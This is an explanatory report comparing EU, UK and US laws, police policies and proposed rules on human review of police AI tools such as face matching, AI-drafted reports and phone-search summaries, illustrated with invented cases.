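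The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police in the EU handle personal data. Article 11 requires national laws to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can authorise exceptions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Under such an exception, a person might look at the case only after the decision, and only because the suspect asked.

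Article 11 bans only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it doesn't specify how much work a human reviewer must do. If a detective receives a face match, glances at the two pictures and arrests the man, the ban may not apply, because a human made the decision. The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, contains a similar ban. European data-protection regulators say a token review isn't enough to avoid it, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The case was about credit, but the same reasoning might cover a face match if detectives routinely arrested whoever came top of the list.

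Article 25 of the directive requires police systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must show the reason, the time and, as far as possible, who did it. In the invented evidence store, the log should record that the supervisor replaced one video and deleted another. But Article 25 doesn't require police to lodge a hash of the log with an outsider, so a supervisor with enough access could still remove the last entries.

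Article 7 comes closest to requiring a check of the source records. Police must take all reasonable steps to avoid passing on personal data that is inaccurate, incomplete or out of date, and must verify its quality beforehand "as far as practicable". This duty could cover a list of phone calls from which a conversion program had left some out. It applies when police transmit data or make it available, not each time an officer relies on an AI tool's output. It also does not require police to find out whether a witness deleted something before handing over a phone. Enforcement can also be slow. The Danish data-protection agency criticised the police over their phone records more than two years after the police had found the faults.

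### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes into much more detail about human oversight. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Annex III includes police tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, profile people during an investigation, or assess someone's risk of offending. It also covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from security footage.

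A deepfake detector that police use to decide whether a video is genuine would probably count as evaluating the reliability of evidence. One could argue otherwise, because the European Commission's original proposal listed deepfake detection by police separately and the final Act doesn't. Transcription and report-drafting tools aren't on the list. The Act also exempts some listed tools that only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a person's assessment, unless they profile people. The summary tool that Detective Constable Amin might use on Owen Reed's phone could therefore fall outside the oversight duties, even though its omissions could decide the case.

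Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the police force to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

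These articles specify what reviewers must be able to do, but they don't specify which documents reviewers must open. Amin could understand a tool perfectly and be free to overrule it at any time without ever playing the recording it had transcribed. The emphasis on awareness may also achieve less than legislators hoped, since teaching students about automation bias in Skitka's flight experiments didn't help them notice what the machine had not flagged.

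For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, border or asylum authorities if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament can therefore exempt its own police, even though they may arrest someone because of a match.

Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If Reed's case had happened in France, Amin could probably have searched for the unknown robber's face without authorisation, but would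 have needed it to look for Reed in a month of footage from the city's cameras. If the judge or authority had refused, she would have had to stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

The same provision prohibits police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search. They must also document each use in the case file. The system's automatic logs can be deleted sooner, because Article 26 requires police to keep them for only six months unless another law sets a different period. A serious criminal case can easily take longer than that to reach trial.

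None of this is a check on the source records. Police must ensure that the data they feed into a high-risk system is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it. The twenty minutes of footage that the shop owner copied in Reed's case could pass that test, because the clip shows the robbery and nothing in it reveals who was standing outside at nine o'clock.

### Which European duties apply now

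Police don't yet have to follow Article 14 or Article 26. Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review (2026) names law enforcement among the uses that get the later date.

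Police forces may have even longer for tools they already own. If a force starts using a face-matching product in June 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the maker significantly changes the design. The extra time applies to the type and model rather than the individual copy, so another force could buy the same unchanged product in 2028 with the same deadline.

Two parts of the AI Act have applied since February 2025. Under Article 4, organisations that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it. The amendment added that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so a short course might be enough. Article 5 bans some uses of AI and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. It also prohibits police from taking an adverse legal decision based solely on a live match. The equivalent rule for recorded footage, in Article 26(10),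 does not apply until December 2027. Until then, someone whom police find by searching recorded footage must rely on the Law Enforcement Directive, as national law applies it.

### What an officer signs in California and Utah

American law has no general equivalent of these European rules. The Spokesman-Review reported in July 2026 that the country had no consistent national framework, but that at least two states, California and Utah, had passed laws on AI-written police reports.

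California's *Penal Code section 13663*, passed as SB 524, requires each police agency to have a policy on reports written fully or partly by AI. Under the policy, a report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI helped to write it. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. According to EFF, this lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the software. The law defines the first draft as the initial text that AI alone produced. Under the law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't simply treat a mistake in it as something the officer claimed.

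The agency must also keep an audit trail showing, at a minimum, who used the AI and which video and audio recordings went into the report. Vendors may not sell police data, but they may look at it to fix faults, reduce bias or improve accuracy.

California's definition of AI mentions tools that draft reports from body or car cameras or turn an officer's dictation into a report, but not face matching or phone searches. The law also doesn't require police to keep the notes an officer gives the software before it writes, so the first draft alone may not show whether the detail about Joe's clenched fists came from Officer Lane or the model.

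Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association welcomed the law in a California Senate press release, arguing that police narratives too often become the default truth even when they contain errors. Some police responded by avoiding the tools. Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* describes a December 2025 order that lets officers use only AI programs their department has authorised. The department had authorised none for reports.

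The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, covers more documents than California's law. It applies to any written police report or other law enforcement record that generative AI helped to create, which could include a summary of a suspect's phone. The record must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy.

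Every Utah agency must also have a policy telling staff which AI tools they may use, for which tasks, and why reviewing the output matters. The law doesn't require anyone to keep a first draft or record which footage the software used. Its certificate is also weaker than California's signature, because a Utah officer certifies that they carried out a review, while a California officer verifies that the facts are true. Neither officer has to certify that they played the recording.

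Utah's senate passed another bill in 2026 that would have required agencies to publish which safeguards they had switched on, such as Axon's planted errors. Legilist's *SB 205* (2026) does not indicate that the bill became law.

### When prosecutors or police departments make the rule

Prosecutors have gone further than either legislature by refusing AI-written reports. Mahony's *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* describes a moratorium that Connecticut's chief prosecutor, Patrick Griffin, imposed with the support of the state police and the police chiefs' association. It stops police from using AI to "draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports" while they test the software and write rules for it. Prosecutors can end the moratorium without a vote in the legislature because it is a policy, not a statute.

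Griffin argued that officers report what they see, smell and fear as well as what they hear. He said that with current technology they would be "essentially swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard". A state police captain replied that software limited to the camera's audio won't fill in gaps. That limit probably reduces invented details, but some AI-generated reports have still referred to officers who were never at the scene.

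Connecticut's public defenders proposed a bill stricter than California's law, but the moratorium superseded it. The bill would have required officers to attest to the accuracy of every page and agencies to keep every draft instead of only the first. The drafts would have shown when a mistake entered the report and when someone corrected it.

In King County, Washington, the prosecutor's office has refused AI-assisted narratives since September 2024. This prevents careless review of such narratives by leaving none to review, but it applies only to written reports. Police in either place could still run a face search, or use software to choose which messages to read, without breaking these rules.

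Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported in November that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies a warning about AI disclosures in their written narratives. The warning came soon after a court commissioner in the county released a drink-driving suspect because he couldn't tell how much of a state trooper's statement AI had written.

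The trooper's own department already had a stricter rule on checking than California or Utah. According to a lawyer for the department, quoted in WOKV's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, a trooper must check the draft against the video and any other evidence there is, make sure that it correctly states who did what, where and when, and fix whatever is wrong. The report then goes to a supervisor for review, and troopers can't use the tool until they complete training.

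That policy didn't help the commissioner, because the notice on the trooper's statement mentioned the software but not any check against the footage. A department that wants judges to trust its review therefore needs to require the comparison and record which materials the officer compared.

Phoenix police, also in Maricopa County, are testing Draft One through December 2026. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) reports that officers must find an error planted in every draft and sign a statement that each report is accurate. The department set these conditions itself too, and it can change them when the trial ends.

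The rules would have different effects if Lane's software turned Joe's "I didn't push him" into a confession. In California, Joe's lawyer could use the audit trail to find the right recording, and could check the first draft to see where the confession came from. In Utah, the lawyer would learn that AI had helped to write the report, but the police might have no draft to hand over. Arizona's state police policy would have required Lane to check the draft against the footage before submitting it, which could have caught the mistake. In Connecticut, Lane would have had to write the report without AI. But if Lane had switched on the camera after Joe first described the fight, none of these rules would have required anyone to look for the missing minutes.

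### British law and the pause on court statements

The United Kingdom has no statute specifically about police use of AI, but the Data Protection Act 2018 regulates automated decisions by police. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it, the 2018 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than the EU directive, because a person who clicks "approve" without looking probably isn't meaningfully involved. The Act doesn't list what the person must examine, though ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

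The amendment also loosened the rules. Police used to need legal authority for any solely automated decision that significantly harmed someone's interests. Now they generally need it, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies a person. For other decisions, they must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it and give them access to human intervention. If these safeguards would prejudice an investigation, police can withhold them, but someone must reconsider the decision with meaningful involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

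These provisions will rarely affect the review of evidence. A constable who arrests someone must personally suspect them, and a police officer or prosecutor decides whether to charge, so these decisions are seldom solely automated. If Amin carefully reads a summary that leaves out the voice note and then makes up her own mind, she has still been meaningfully involved.

The 2018 Act also has a version of the European duty to verify data before passing it on, and it requires police to keep similar logs. But the 2025 Act removed the requirement to log why someone consulted or disclosed a record. An inspector can still find out that the supervisor opened a video at 23:10, but may have no recorded reason to test.

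The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 is older than the rules on automated decisions but may matter more in practice because, unlike those rules, it gives Amin a reason to look beyond the tool's output. It requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. Amin would arguably breach it if she knew that Reed claimed to have been asleep at a friend's flat and checked only the messages that the software had flagged.

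Police forces also have their own policies. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires "human challenge and oversight" in all use of AI. Staff must understand how the algorithm operates and have enough training to be "fully equipped to identify any errors", but no training could equip an officer to identify an error in a record they have never seen. The policy also requires logging for each AI system, controls on who can change its data, and alerts for unexpected changes. People setting up an AI project must consider whether its data is complete and accurate, but the policy doesn't require officers to repeat this check for each case.

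In June 2026, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, told forces to pause some uses of AI. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that several forces had started using commercial tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them, and that Murray had stepped in to stop some of these projects. The article calls the pause an order, but Murray's own words were milder ("We need to slow it down a bit"), and the article doesn't identify any legal power behind it.

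Murray wants technology in the criminal justice system to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it doesn't translate into an error rate that a police force could test. He still supports using AI to analyse security footage and large volumes of digital evidence, where he thinks police can manage the risks more easily.

He also said that every force would have a policy telling staff to "check everything that it produces". This is good advice for a transcript or a court statement. But in a search of 40,000 phone items, the software produces only the messages it flags, so an officer could follow the policy fully without checking any of the messages it passed over.

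### The answers compared

| Rule | Who must review? | What must they check? | What must police keep? | Must anyone check that source records are unaltered and complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive (law, applied through national statutes) | A person, unless national law allows a solely automated decision | Not specified | Logs of changes, access, disclosure and deletion | In part: the quality of data before police pass it on |
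| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (law, from December 2027) | Trained staff with authority; two people for biometric matches, unless the law exempts police | Whether the system is working properly and what its output means | System logs for at least six months; a note of each search of recorded footage | No |
| California (statute) | The officer who prepared the report | That the facts are true and correct | The first AI draft, the user's identity and a list of the footage used | No |
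| Utah (statute) | The author of the record | Its accuracy | No drafts or audit trail | No |
| Connecticut and King County (prosecutors' policies) | Nobody, because police may not use or submit AI-written reports | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Arizona state police (department policy) | The trooper, then a supervisor | The draft against footage and other evidence | Not specified in the lawyer's account | No |
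| UK Data Protection Act (statute) | A person with meaningful involvement, or a safeguard such as later human intervention | Not specified | Logs, without the reason for access | In part, as in the EU directive |
| Surrey and Sussex (police policy) | Trained staff | The output, for errors | Logs for each AI system | Only data quality, when setting up a project |

### What happens if nobody does the review

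Few of these rules provide an automatic penalty. California's law doesn't contain one, and it doesn't prevent prosecutors from using a report that breaks it. Another California statute makes it a crime for an officer to include a material statement in a crime report knowing it is false. An officer who signs a report without reading it may not know that any of it is false, and so could be the hardest to prosecute. Utah agencies must warn staff that the agency head may discipline them for breaking the agency's AI policy.

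In the EU, people can complain to a data-protection regulator and seek compensation, but national law determines whether a court can still hear the evidence. Once the AI Act's duties apply, regulators will be able to fine those who break them, although each country decides how far it will fine public bodies such as the police. In England and Wales, the data-protection regulator can take action against a force. A judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial too unfair, but a missed check doesn't automatically lead to exclusion.

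A prosecutor's refusal can have a quicker effect, because a report the prosecutor won't accept can't support a charge until somebody rewrites it. Courts can also act quickly, but the effect doesn't always last. The Arizona commissioner said his order didn't prevent the drink-driving case from going ahead, and ABC15 reports that the suspect was due back in court on 12 November, two weeks after his arrest.

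The officer may face the most serious consequences later, as a witness. Police1 describes a federal case in Chicago in which Judge Sara Ellis questioned immigration agents' credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a report on the use of force. She also found discrepancies between official accounts and the video. An appeals court later set aside her preliminary injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case didn't create a binding rule on AI-written reports. But American prosecutors generally have to tell the defence about evidence that casts doubt on an officer's honesty, so one unchecked report could damage an officer's credibility in later trials.

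## What would the proposed rules change?

Lawmakers and judges in the United States and Britain have proposed rules that would mainly make police disclose their use of AI and keep more records of it. None of the proposals would require an officer to check that the source records in a case are unaltered and complete. A draft evidence rule for American federal courts comes closest, because it would let a judge ask whether the software had enough data to support its answer. None of these proposals was in force in early December 2026.

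### New York's disclosure bill

Two New York State Assembly committees held a hearing on police use of AI on 30 November 2026. WKBW reports that one proposal discussed there would require police departments to publish which AI systems they use and document when those systems are used in an investigation. WKBW doesn't give a bill number, but the description fits Assembly Bill 9253-A, *An Act to amend the executive law*, which Linda Rosenthal introduced in November 2025.

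The bill covers any AI that aids an investigation, including face matching, number-plate readers and tools that help write reports. It exempts spell checkers and administrative software that doesn't materially affect investigations, such as document management tools. The exemption wouldn't cover a phone-search program that determines which messages a detective reads, though a vendor might call it "document management".

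A police agency would have to publish a description of each new product at least 90 days before using it, including its limitations and permitted uses. It would also have to publish any internal checks of how well the product performs. But the bill doesn't require such checks, so an agency that had never tested its software would apparently have none to publish.

Police would also have to disclose in their case report that they used AI, name the tool, and state whether it generated a lead or helped identify someone. After an arrest, the report would go to the prosecutor and the accused. The Kentucky detective who swore that he had used "investigative tools" to find Alain Vizcay Osorio would have had to name the face-matching software.

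This duty to disclose extends to results from other people's software. It could help someone like Kimberlee Williams, whose name came from a face search run by a stranger. But two of the counties that charged her reportedly didn't know about the search, so they couldn't have disclosed it.

If Owen Reed's robbery case had happened in Buffalo, his lawyer would learn that face matching had produced his name and that a tool had searched his phone. The bill wouldn't entitle the lawyer to see the five other candidates or the words Detective Constable Amin searched for, though New York's ordinary discovery rules might.

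Anyone who writes a report with generative AI would have to certify that they had read it and reviewed it for accuracy, much as in Utah. The agency would have to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. The audit trail would have to cover more than California's, identifying every change after the first draft and all the materials used, including phone records and "other inputs".

Officer Lane's notes presumably count as an input, so the audit trail might show whether the detail about Joe's clenched fists came from Lane or from the software. However, the bill requires the trail only to "identify" the materials, and a vendor could argue that it only has to log that notes existed, which Axon already does. Lawmakers could settle this by requiring the program to keep the text of the notes.

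The bill wouldn't require Lane to compare the draft with the recording, or anyone to corroborate a face match before an arrest. It also wouldn't help with gaps in the evidence, such as the minutes before Lane switched the camera on.

The bill's enforcement is weakest when an agency doesn't disclose that it used AI in a particular case, which is when a defendant would most need it. Residents could sue an agency for failing to publish its list of tools or adopt a policy, but not for undisclosed use in a case. The attorney general could sue over that, and a defendant could raise it in the criminal court under existing law.

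### What the witnesses in New York wanted

Pauline Sernik, a public defender, asked the committees how people can challenge an arrest if they don't know how they became suspects. The bill's disclosure requirements would largely address this concern. Jackie Gosdigian, also a public defender, objected that AI trained on past policing data will reproduce the disproportionate targeting of Black and brown communities. Disclosure would help less with this problem, because publishing a tool's name doesn't reduce its bias.

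The attorney general's office also wanted stronger oversight and warned that AI-written reports could be inaccurate. Tyler Nims, who leads its unit on police misconduct, called for agencies to disclose their tools and publish their policies, according to *Police use of AI in New York* (2026). Raymond Tierney, the president of the state's district attorneys' association, stressed that AI helps investigators and said that prosecutors and their supervisors should remain responsible for decisions. That would keep them accountable for mistakes without requiring any particular check.

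Under the bill, each agency's policy would have to ban any use of AI it didn't expressly authorise, and be at least as strict as a model written by the attorney general. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project therefore slightly overstated the case when she told the committees that the bill doesn't "ban or restrict in any way" the use of AI by police.

The 90-day wait also restricts police, and the bill has no exception for emergencies. Because "use" includes accessing data from another agency's AI, a small department could arguably break the law by following up a kidnapping lead from an unlisted federal tool. Lawmakers could fix this by letting police act first and publish afterwards.

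The bill tracker *Police Must Reveal AI Use* lists the bill as being in the Assembly's Codes Committee and identifies a matching Senate bill, S10425. LegiScan's *New York Legislature* shows the 2025–2026 session as adjourned, so a sponsor will have to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January. Several lawmakers said they expected to propose more measures.

New York lawmakers have also considered a bill, described in Legilist's *A 7172*, that would have the state's criminal justice agency write a protocol for AI and face matching in investigations. It reached the Ways and Means Committee in May 2026, and a bill on the same subject, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2026), followed that month. The protocol could require officers to corroborate a match, but only if the agency chose to include that requirement.

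Another proposal, from Senator Michelle Hinchey and Rosenthal, would make government agencies delete number-plate records within 48 hours, with some exceptions. This would protect drivers from the kind of month-long search that a federal judge found unlawful in Oklahoma. But it could destroy evidence that helps a suspect, such as the plate records that showed no sign of Robert Dillon's car near the restaurant. Police could reduce this risk by preserving the records for the relevant place and time as soon as someone reports a crime.

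### More signatures and more drafts in Connecticut

As Mahony describes it, the Connecticut public defenders' bill of 2026 would have covered only AI-written reports. It would have required clear labels, made officers attest to every page, made agencies keep every draft, and limited software developers' ability to sell the reports.

Attesting to each page would make it harder for an officer to claim later that they had skimmed the report and missed a page. It probably wouldn't make the officer much more careful, since attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. The officer could also attest to a page without playing the recording.

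Keeping every draft is more useful. Suppose the software writes "Joe pushed Carl", and Lane corrects this to "Carl said that Joe pushed him". A sergeant finds the correction too weak and sends the report back, so Lane restores the original sentence. The first draft and the signed report now contain the same words. Only the draft in between shows that Lane knew the software had turned an accusation into a fact. (New York's record of changes would show this too.)

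The moratorium that superseded the bill probably has little effect on Connecticut police for now, because the president of the police chiefs' association believed fewer than five departments had explored the software. New Haven was testing Draft One only on low-priority calls without an arrest. Michael Lawlor, a former co-chairman of the legislature's judiciary committee, thinks wider use is to some extent inevitable. If he is right, when the moratorium ends the state will have to decide which drafts to keep.

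### Britain's plan for face matching

The British government has concentrated on who may run a search. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) proposed a law for face matching and other ways of identifying people, such as by voice or gait. It asked whether the law should also cover software that infers emotions or actions, or recognises clothing, bags and cars. The proposal did not cover transcription, summaries or report drafting. In Reed's case, the law would cover the face match but not the phone search that missed the voice note.

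British police make over 25,000 face searches a month on their national database. The consultation suggested that trained staff could run some searches without further permission, while others might need approval from a senior officer or an independent body. As an example, it gave the existing guidance on live face recognition, which normally requires a superintendent's written approval. In an emergency an inspector can approve its use, but a superintendent must then decide as soon as practicable whether it continues.

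The Home Office also asked about searches of passport and immigration photographs. The safeguards it suggested were approval by a senior officer or an independent body, and search records that either could review.

An approval like this comes before the search, but the mistakes in the American wrongful arrests came after it. Before a search, a superintendent can judge whether the crime is serious enough to justify it, but can't know whether the top candidate will be an innocent lookalike. None of the consultation's 17 questions covers what an officer must check before acting on a match.

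That omission matters more as the collections get bigger. If one person in 50,000 is a close enough lookalike, a passport collection of 50 million photographs would contain far more of them than the five or so in St. Louis's police collection:

50,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 1,000

The search might be worth making when police have no other way to identify someone, but its result would need much stronger corroboration.

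Limiting searches to serious crimes would prevent some mistakes, such as those involving Jason Vernau and Osorio, who were suspects in cheque cases. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 62% found it acceptable to use face matching on recorded images for fraud, compared with 91% for murder. But excluding fraud would leave some real frauds unsolved, and a seriousness test wouldn't have protected Christopher Gatlin, whom police accused of a violent attack.

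The government replied in November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and duties, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the body could pause deployments, and police would have to show independent evidence that their software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. These measures should help to identify faulty systems, but individual officers will still have to catch the wrong matches that a good system produces.

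The same article describes a review by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator. The review found that police needed to improve their oversight by checking for accuracy and bias, and by making sure they were allowed to use the images in the collections they search. The second check would cover whether police may hold these source records, but not whether the records are complete or correctly labelled.

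William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what "meaningful oversight" would mean in practice. He also asked whether the new body will have enough money and expertise, and which duties Parliament will put in the statute instead of a code of practice, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. The government intends to make the new law through its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster made his statement in mid-November.

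The campaign group Big Brother Watch argues that codes of practice offer "little legal accountability if breached", and wants police to stop expanding their use of the technology until stronger safeguards exist. The objection is fair, but its strength depends on how Parliament drafts the law. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, courts must take a breach of the investigators' code into account when it is relevant, even though the breach is not itself a crime. Parliament could give a face-matching code the same status, and the code could require independent evidence before an arrest.

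### Who would have to prove what in American courts

Two draft changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply once the evidence reaches a federal judge. Many states model their own rules on the federal ones, but the changes wouldn't bind state courts, which hear most American criminal cases.

**Proposed Rule 707** would hold some machine-generated evidence to the requirements that Rule 702 already sets for expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Rule 707 would apply when a lawyer offers a machine's output without an expert, if a person giving the same evidence would have had to satisfy Rule 702. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

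Before American prosecutors could tell a jury that software had identified Reed as the man in the shop video, they would have to show that the method worked on similar footage. A vendor's accuracy figure for clear passport photographs wouldn't be enough. In England and Wales, by contrast, courts presume that a computer worked correctly until the defence produces evidence that it may not have.

The words "sufficient facts or data" could lead a judge to ask about missing records. If a program had mapped a suspect's movements from a phone list that was missing calls, like the Danish one, the defence could argue that the data was insufficient. But someone would first have to discover or suspect the gap, and the rule doesn't require the police to look for gaps.

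Rule 707 would also come too late for most victims of a wrong face match. The federal evidence rules mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant. If police use a match to find a suspect and a witness then picks that person out of a line-up, prosecutors can present the witness at trial without introducing the match as evidence. Osorio's case never reached trial, so the rule would not have helped him.

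The rule could also encourage lawyers to offer software output without an expert. A defence lawyer can ask an expert why a blurred image is good enough, but can't cross-examine the software. A judge could deal with this by requiring a witness whenever the written evidence leaves such questions open.

The judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the draft could not take effect before December 2027.

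**Draft Rule 901(c)** deals with suspected AI fabrications. At present, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. A witness who recognises the voice may be enough. The draft would add two steps:

1. The side challenging the recording must produce enough evidence for a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of it.
2. If it does, the side offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not.

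Suppose prosecutors have a recording in which Reed seems to confess, and a neighbour says the voice is Reed's. Reed's lawyer can't start the process just by saying the recording might be a deepfake. If the lawyer shows that the neighbour had bought a voice-cloning program and made several other fake recordings of Reed, the judge might well move to the second step. If the judge then thought there was a 40% chance that the recording was genuine, the draft would require the judge to exclude it, whereas the present rule would allow the jury to hear it as long as a reasonable jury could believe the neighbour.

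The first step protects genuine recordings from baseless challenges, but it puts the initial burden on the side that may not have the original file. A deepfake detector's score might be the only evidence a defendant could afford, and such scores are unreliable on unfamiliar material. The draft also wouldn't cover a real video with a false date, a staged discovery of drugs, or footage cut short by hand. Lawyers would have to challenge those under the existing rules.

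The committee kept draft Rule 901(c) in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, because courts had seen few disputes over deepfakes and could use the existing rules. With a draft ready, the committee could act faster if disputes became more common or the existing rules proved inadequate.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would review? | What would police keep? | Would anyone have to check source records for changes and gaps? |
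|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Bill 9253-A | Session adjourned; needs reintroducing | The author of an AI-assisted report | The first draft and a record of changes and inputs | No |
| Connecticut public defenders' bill | Overtaken by the moratorium | The officer, attesting to every page | Every draft | No |
| UK biometrics framework | Government plan for the Police Reform Bill | Not settled | Not settled | Not in the published plan |
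| US Rule 707 | Draft, after public comment | A federal judge | Nothing extra | No, but the data must be sufficient |
| US Rule 901(c) | Draft held in reserve | A federal judge, after a supported challenge | Nothing extra | Only whether the disputed item is authentic |

### Should the law require a review?

Police have good reasons to worry about mandatory review. It takes officers away from other work, and a delay can be dangerous when someone is missing or a suspect is still armed. The burden would be heavier in small departments, which may have nobody free to make a second check. Reviewers can also make a good tool's results worse, so a law requiring a person to approve every output could do harm as the software improved. Ben Green's objection to relying on human review also applies when the law requires that review.

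The strongest argument for a legal duty is that police have often skipped even easy checks, such as properly considering the name on Jason Killinger's driving licence. Many American departments made arrests without independent evidence despite having policies that treated a face match as only a lead. If a check is optional, a supervisor can tell the officer to do more urgent work instead. A legal duty would give the officer a reason to refuse and the force a reason to budget time for the check.

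The amount of work depends heavily on what the law requires officers to review. If every face search on the British national database needed half an hour of checking, 25,000 searches a month would take 12,500 hours. If one officer can spend 150 hours a month on this work, Britain would need about 83 officers, or roughly two for each of the 43 regional forces in England and Wales. The real number could be lower, because many searches produce nobody worth pursuing, or higher if officers had to wait for bank records and visit employers. Either way, police could plausibly provide enough officers.

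In a large fraud case with four million documents, reading each one for ten seconds would take one person over 11,000 hours, or about six working years. A law that required an officer to read them all would in effect ban the investigation or encourage officers to falsely sign that they had done so. A more realistic law would require a review of a random sample of what the software left out, a targeted search for material that supports the suspect's account, and a record of what nobody read.

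Patrick Griffin, Connecticut's chief prosecutor, told Mahony that prosecutors are in the business of "accuracy and not merely efficiency". Police can often have both if the law makes the duty to review an AI result depend on how police use it next. A detective could follow up a face match immediately but would need independent evidence before making an arrest based on it, as Detroit agreed in its settlement. For real emergencies, the British guidance on live face recognition offers a workable model, in which an officer acts at once and a more senior officer must soon decide whether to continue. For an arrest, the senior officer should also have to examine the evidence against the match, such as a timesheet showing that the suspect was working in another state.
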